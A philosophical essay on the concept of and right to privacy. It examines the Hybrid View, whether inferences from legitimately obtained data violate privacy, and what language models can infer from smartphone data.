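Munch doesn't apply the Hybrid View to his two new cases, but it gives a different result for each. In the 2023 article, Munch and Mainz say that someone who opens a diary in a language he can't read doesn't perceive what it conveys, which suggests that the diary reader in Munch's case, who can read it, does. Although the reader draws the wrong conclusions, the Hybrid View therefore implies that the subject has lost privacy about what she wrote, much as the subject in Defeat lost privacy to an observer who didn't believe what he saw. The case thus doesn't undermine the premise that every violation involves a loss.

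The unwatched camera is a counterexample to the premise that every privacy violation requires a loss of privacy. Nobody perceives the subject or forms a new belief about her. Munch and Mainz could say that the camera perceives her, but they leave open whether machines can perceive and claim only that typical human perception affects privacy. So on their view she hasn't lost any privacy, and if the premise is true, the observer hasn't violated her privacy by filming her at home. That is very hard to believe, so we should give up the premise.

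But Sequence depends on that premise. If privacy can be violated without being lost, the second look at the safe might be such a violation, and a defender of the Belief-Based View no longer needs perception to explain it. Munch's later paper therefore undermines one of the two main arguments for the Hybrid View. It doesn't affect the other, Defeat, which rests on the direct judgement that the subject has lost privacy, not on a claim about wrongdoing.

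The inquiry account also has trouble with Sequence. The observer who X-rays the safe again already knows what is in it. He may look again out of habit or for pleasure, without wanting to answer any question, so he isn't inquiring by Munch's original definition. The amended account covers him, since X-raying a safe could be part of an inquiry. But it doesn't explain very well what is wrong with the second look, because inquiry is supposed to matter because it leads to knowledge, and he already had that knowledge.

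A natural solution is to combine the two papers. If perceiving someone is one way of taking away their privacy, the right to privacy should protect people against attempts to perceive them as well as to learn about them. The second look is wrong because the observer sees what he has no right to see. The hidden camera is wrong because it gathers material that would let him see or learn such things later. This keeps Munch's idea that the right forbids the means to an end, but the end now includes perceiving someone as well as learning about them. It is still just as hard to say at what point an act begins to count as a means to that end.

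### How much the cases can settle

In *Privacy*, Powell (2025) argues that philosophers rely too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions when they define the right to privacy. She thinks this method may be appropriate for the concept of privacy, but that we can also ask which values the right serves. She names autonomy, the capacity for relationships, and non-domination (roughly, not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power). She therefore understands the right as control over privacy, which includes both the ability to block access to information and some claims to disclose it where one chooses.

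The dispute between Munch and Véliz illustrates her point. They disagree about whether buying an X-ray device can violate someone's right to privacy, and more examples of the same kind are unlikely to settle it. Non-domination gives us a reason to side with Véliz, because a neighbour who can look through someone's walls whenever he likes has power over that person even if he never looks. Intuitions still count as evidence on this approach, so someone who is confident that buying the device without using it violates no right could conclude that non-domination probably isn't one of the values behind the right to privacy.

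Powell's objection matters less for Defeat, which is about the concept of privacy, than for Sequence, which uses an intuition about a violation to reach a conclusion about what privacy is.

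## Does inferring a truth about someone from data violate their privacy?

On the Hybrid View, an observer who infers a truth about the subject on good grounds reduces her privacy, as in the case Inferences. The definition doesn't settle whether he also violates her right to privacy, and Munch and Mainz chose not to offer a full account of that right in the 2023 article. Each had already published his own answer. Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that inferences from legitimately obtained information never violate the right, while Munch (2021) argues in *Don’t Look* that inferences from statistics sometimes do.

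### The neighbour's pickup truck

According to what Mainz calls the Inference Principle, someone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they want from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. "Legitimately" is a moral term here, about how the person got the information rather than how good their evidence is.

In one of Mainz's examples, the subject owns a pickup truck and often bores her neighbour, the observer, with technical details about it. The observer, a data scientist, decides to find out how she is likely to vote. He trains a model on public data and finds that people with her type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, so the model predicts that she very probably does too. She does vote Republican, but she would rather he didn't know, and she has no idea that her truck could reveal this. Mainz thinks the observer hasn't violated her right to privacy,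 because she told him about the truck herself, anyone could have used the data, and he only combined the two. Timnit Gebru and colleagues showed in 2017, using Google Street View, that the correlation is real.

None of this conflicts with the Hybrid View, because Mainz accepts that an inference can reduce someone's privacy and denies only that it breaches a right.

Mainz's main argument borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of justice. Nozick held that if people start from a just distribution of goods and change it only by just steps, the result is just, however unequal it is. To judge a distribution, we therefore need to know how it came about. Mainz applies the same reasoning to inferred information. If the observer got both premises legitimately and reasoned correctly, it is hard to see which step could have been wrong. He adds that his principle avoids a common complaint about Nozick, since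 people who object to unequal wealth don't usually mind that one neighbour knows more about them than another.

But Nozick's argument needs every step to be just, and inferring is one of the steps. Someone who thinks the observer should not have worked out the subject's vote won't accept that this step was just. So the analogy only shows what follows if inferring is just.

Mainz finds more support in Thomson, who held that we can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing something about him". If she is right, any violation must lie in how the observer gained the knowledge. But inference is part of how the observer gained it, and on Munch's account inference can be a step in an inquiry, so one can accept Thomson's claim about knowing and still object to the inference.

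Another worry is that if inferring could violate rights, then merely having certain thoughts could too, which most philosophers deny. This is a good defence of someone who reasons in his head, but it does little to defend the observer with the truck. Mainz points out that the computer makes the inference in that case, and he takes this to show that the principle survives even if thoughts can be wrongful. It seems to me to count against the principle, because running a model on a neighbour is an act, and we could object to it without policing anyone's thoughts.

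The principle doesn't cover illegitimately obtained data. If the observer had stolen the subject's records, his inference might or might not be a further violation. Mainz concedes that companies and governments have obtained much of their personal data illegitimately. He makes another concession in a footnote, which may matter more. If the observer asks for information because he knows what he can infer from it, and knows that the subject doesn't realise this and would object, we might say that he got the information by deception, and the principle wouldn't apply. This describes a good deal of commercial data collection, such as an app that asks for a phone's location in order to estimate the owner's income. The principle may therefore permit much less than Mainz suggests when he concludes that data analytics is permissible "in a surprisingly wide range of cases".

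### Annabel's DNA

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, defend the opposite view. They begin with Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of the people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The charity reasoned that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. Many people disagreed, and Samaritans permanently took the app offline nine days after launching it.

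Their main case is imaginary. Annabel is a famous actress who hides a rare genetic disorder. She donates her DNA to science and agrees to post it online under her name, not knowing that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, detects it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy, because they believe people can waive a right only intentionally, and Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis. Similarly, someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car hasn't given the car away.

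Surprisingly, this view implies that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right if he met her at a party and deduced her disorder from her stories, even if he never told anyone. Rumbold and Wilson accept this where the observer knows that she is trying to hide the disorder, but they say the duty not to infer it lapses when he can't help doing so.

Mainz first replies that people may be able to waive rights unintentionally. On some accounts, consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate something they didn't intend. He credits this point to Munch. But this reply doesn't help him much in Annabel's case. By posting her DNA, she surely communicated that people could look at it, but it is much less clear that she communicated permission to diagnose her.

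Mainz also returns to the truck example. Suppose the observer learned about the correlation before the subject moved in, and knows he won't be able to stop himself from applying it to her. Mainz argues that on Rumbold and Wilson's view, the observer ought to look away when she drives up and put his fingers in his ears when she talks about her truck, even though she wants him to listen. If the observer lacked the logical skills to draw the conclusion, he might also have a duty not to take an introductory logic course.

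This is an effective objection to a duty never to end up knowing. But in the Holmes case, Rumbold and Wilson object to making an *effort* to deduce what someone is hiding. A neighbour who trains a model to find out how she votes makes a considerable effort. If the duty covers only deliberate attempts like this, it doesn't require neighbours to avoid what they can't help noticing.

The example also combines two acts, since Brian infers the diagnosis and then publishes it. The Inference Principle concerns only the inference, so one could accept it and still condemn him for going to the newspapers. Mainz makes that position harder to defend by adding that someone who waives the right to privacy over some information also waives it over anything inferred from that information. If so, Annabel has no privacy complaint against Brian at all, which is hard to believe. The principle doesn't need this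 addition and would be more plausible without it.

### When other people's disclosures give someone away

In a later paper, *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz discuss a man who posts online that he is genetically predisposed to heart disease, and so reveals the same about his identical twin. They reject the general claim that sharing information about oneself can by itself violate other people's right to privacy because of what it lets others infer. People usually can't tell what others will be able to infer, so it would be unfair to give them a duty they can't reliably follow. Genetic information may be an exception, since it is common knowledge that it reveals things about relatives.

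Munch and Mainz leave open whether the person who draws the inference does anything wrong. But they also conclude that sharing something doesn't waive whatever rights people may have against inferences from it, because they can't foresee those inferences either. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Mainz said about waivers in 2022, and it helps Annabel.

### Is a prediction as bad as an X-ray?

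Munch's own argument doesn't depend on what people waive. He compares using an X-ray device on someone's safe with inferring private facts about a person from statistics. A statistical inference moves from "most Fs are Gs" and "this is an F" to "this is probably a G". The observer seems to get less from this than from a look inside the safe, because seeing something can justify believing it outright, whereas statistics may justify only a degree of confidence, called a credence. Such inferences may therefore seem too weak to violate anyone's privacy.

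Munch responds that the most influential explanations of why privacy violations are bad also apply to confident predictions, at least with some plausible further premises. One explanation is that people may abuse what they find out. For example, an employer who wants to avoid hiring pregnant women can act on a 90% probability that an applicant is pregnant almost as easily as on a stolen medical record. Munch concludes that there is no principled reason to treat evidence from statistical inferences differently from evidence obtained by X-raying private property. He thinks people have an interest in "credal privacy", which they lose when others become confident enough about their private affairs.

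Elsewhere in the dissertation Munch goes further and challenges Thomson's claim about "simply knowing". He argues that the right to privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgement about each other's private affairs. He admits that this depends on controversial assumptions, including that people have enough direct control over what they believe.

Mainz answers the comparison with X-rays only briefly, in a footnote. He says the Inference Principle explains why we often object to X-rays but not to statistics, since the statistician may have obtained all his information legitimately. This assumes the principle, so it won't persuade Munch. But the reply has some force, because two acts can damage the same interest when only one of them violates a right, as when a shopkeeper loses her livelihood to an arsonist rather than to a better shop across the road. Munch gives good reason to think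 that having weaker evidence doesn't excuse the observer, but he would need a further argument to show that the observer may not reason from what the subject freely told him.

I think the most plausible position lies between the two. An observer doesn't need permission for every conclusion he draws, but he can wrong the subject by setting out to uncover what he knows she is trying to hide, even if he starts from information she gave him. This view agrees with the Inference Principle in most everyday cases but conflicts with it in the truck case.

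### Counting losses among 100 truck owners

It is also unclear how much privacy people lose through statistical inferences. Suppose that 100 people own a certain model of truck and 90 of them vote Republican. An analyst knows only these figures about the owners, and believes of each owner that he or she votes Republican. Nobody perceives a vote, so on the Hybrid View, how much privacy the owners lose depends entirely on the analyst's beliefs.

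- If a warranted belief is enough for a loss, and a 90% chance is enough for warrant, all 100 owners lose privacy about how they vote.
- If the belief must also be true, 90 do.
- If bare statistics never warrant a belief, none do.

The last answer is worth taking seriously because the analyst knows that ten of his 100 beliefs are false, so he can't hold them all without contradicting what he knows. He can properly believe only that any given owner *very probably* votes Republican, which is also all that the computer infers in Mainz's example.

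Still, a count of zero leaves something out, because anyone who wanted to send abuse to Republicans would now have a mailing list made up mostly of them. As with the woman whose rubbish suggested that she might be pregnant, it seems better to say that the 90 have each lost some privacy, though less than if the analyst had seen their ballots. The Hybrid View could say this only if it counted confidence that falls short of belief. The other ten would receive the abuse too, so the analyst puts more people at risk than lose privacy. If he obtained his figures legitimately, the Inference Principle implies that he violated nobody's right to privacy, whichever count is correct.

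### What a language model can infer from a phone

Real systems use much richer data than a list of trucks. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that collects a phone's current location, contacts, calendar entries and ten photos. It sends them to two of Meta's Llama models to search for sensitive facts about the owner. The researchers had 465 people in the United States run the app on their own phones and rate five inferences each.

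The participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate, but 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. One accurate inference was that a participant had struggled with ADHD and was taking the drug Concerta for it. In another case, the system suggested a pregnancy based on a calendar entry containing the word "Ultrasound". About a quarter of the inferences concerned "the participant or someone close to them", so the systems also use one person's data to infer things about others.

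Radway and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, because they had only eight graphics processors and about three minutes for each participant, and an advertising company would have far more. Their models also date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. On the other hand, about half of the eligible people they recruited declined to take part, and the system was designed to select the inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right.

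Someone who knew only that this system had produced a statement would have roughly even odds that it was fully accurate. That isn't enough for a warranted belief, so we can't count every correct inference as a loss of privacy. But someone who also saw the calendar entry would have better evidence than the system's average accuracy suggests. Some of the results were hardly inferences at all. In one case, the system reported a participant's car insurance policy number, which is more like looking into the safe than predicting its contents.

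The participants had agreed to all this, so the Inference Principle implies that the researchers didn't violate their right to privacy by drawing the inferences. The case of the people in their contact lists, who hadn't agreed to anything, is less clear. Mainz concedes that Facebook may have acted illegitimately by collecting contact details from its users without their friends' consent.

He also suggests that people should sometimes be more careful, since many of them know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. The study gives some reason to doubt that they know how much companies can infer. Radway and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were with sharing each kind of data, before and after they saw the inferences, and found statistically significant changes. If even people who had signed up for the study learned something from it, ordinary users probably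 don't foresee how much they are revealing.

### Can a machine be the observer?

The study's participants read the results first, and the researchers saw each inference only in the form the participant chose to share, either in full or as a summary. Whether the participants had already lost privacy before the researchers saw the inferences depends on whether a machine can be an observer.

Kevin Macnish has argued that computers don't reduce anyone's privacy by storing and analysing data. As Munch and Mainz report his view, a loss of privacy requires semantic understanding, so someone has to grasp what the information means, and computers don't. Munch and Mainz aren't sure he is right, but they think their view is compatible with his requirement, because ordinary human perception involves understanding too. For example, someone who knows Russian will probably experience Russian letters differently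 from someone who doesn't. This is why, on their view, someone who can't read a diary perceives only the letters on the page.

Munch and Mainz leave the question of artificial perception open. They note that the Belief-Based View faces the same difficulty, since a machine might have states that work enough like human beliefs to matter.

Computers used to resemble the person who can't read the diary, but a language model that finds "Ultrasound" in a calendar and suggests a pregnancy behaves much more like the person who can. Anyone who still says the model understands nothing must take understanding to require something beyond the ability to work out what a text conveys, perhaps consciousness, and would need to explain why privacy depends on it.

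We don't have to settle this if a person reads the output. A reader with good reason to trust the system will form a warranted belief, even without knowing how the system reached its conclusion, and the subject loses privacy just as she would through testimony. But if the reader has no idea whether the system is reliable, his belief probably isn't warranted, and the Hybrid View implies that the subject keeps her privacy even when the system is right.

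Inference is harder to judge when nobody reads the output. Suppose a company's advertising system infers that a woman is pregnant and starts showing her adverts for prams, but no employee ever finds out. If only human minds count, she has lost no privacy, just as someone who is filmed loses none if nobody watches the recording. But an unwatched recording doesn't affect the person filmed, whereas this inference is already changing what the woman sees, and a lender's system could refuse her a loan on the same basis. It would be strange to say that her pregnancy is still private from the advertising company.

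We might avoid this result without attributing a mind to the machine. Munch thinks groups can know things as well as inquire into them. If a company can know what its systems have inferred, then the company is the observer, and the subject has lost privacy to it even though none of its employees knows anything about her. Defenders of the Hybrid View would then have to explain when a company believes something, and it isn't obvious that storing a prediction and acting on it is enough.
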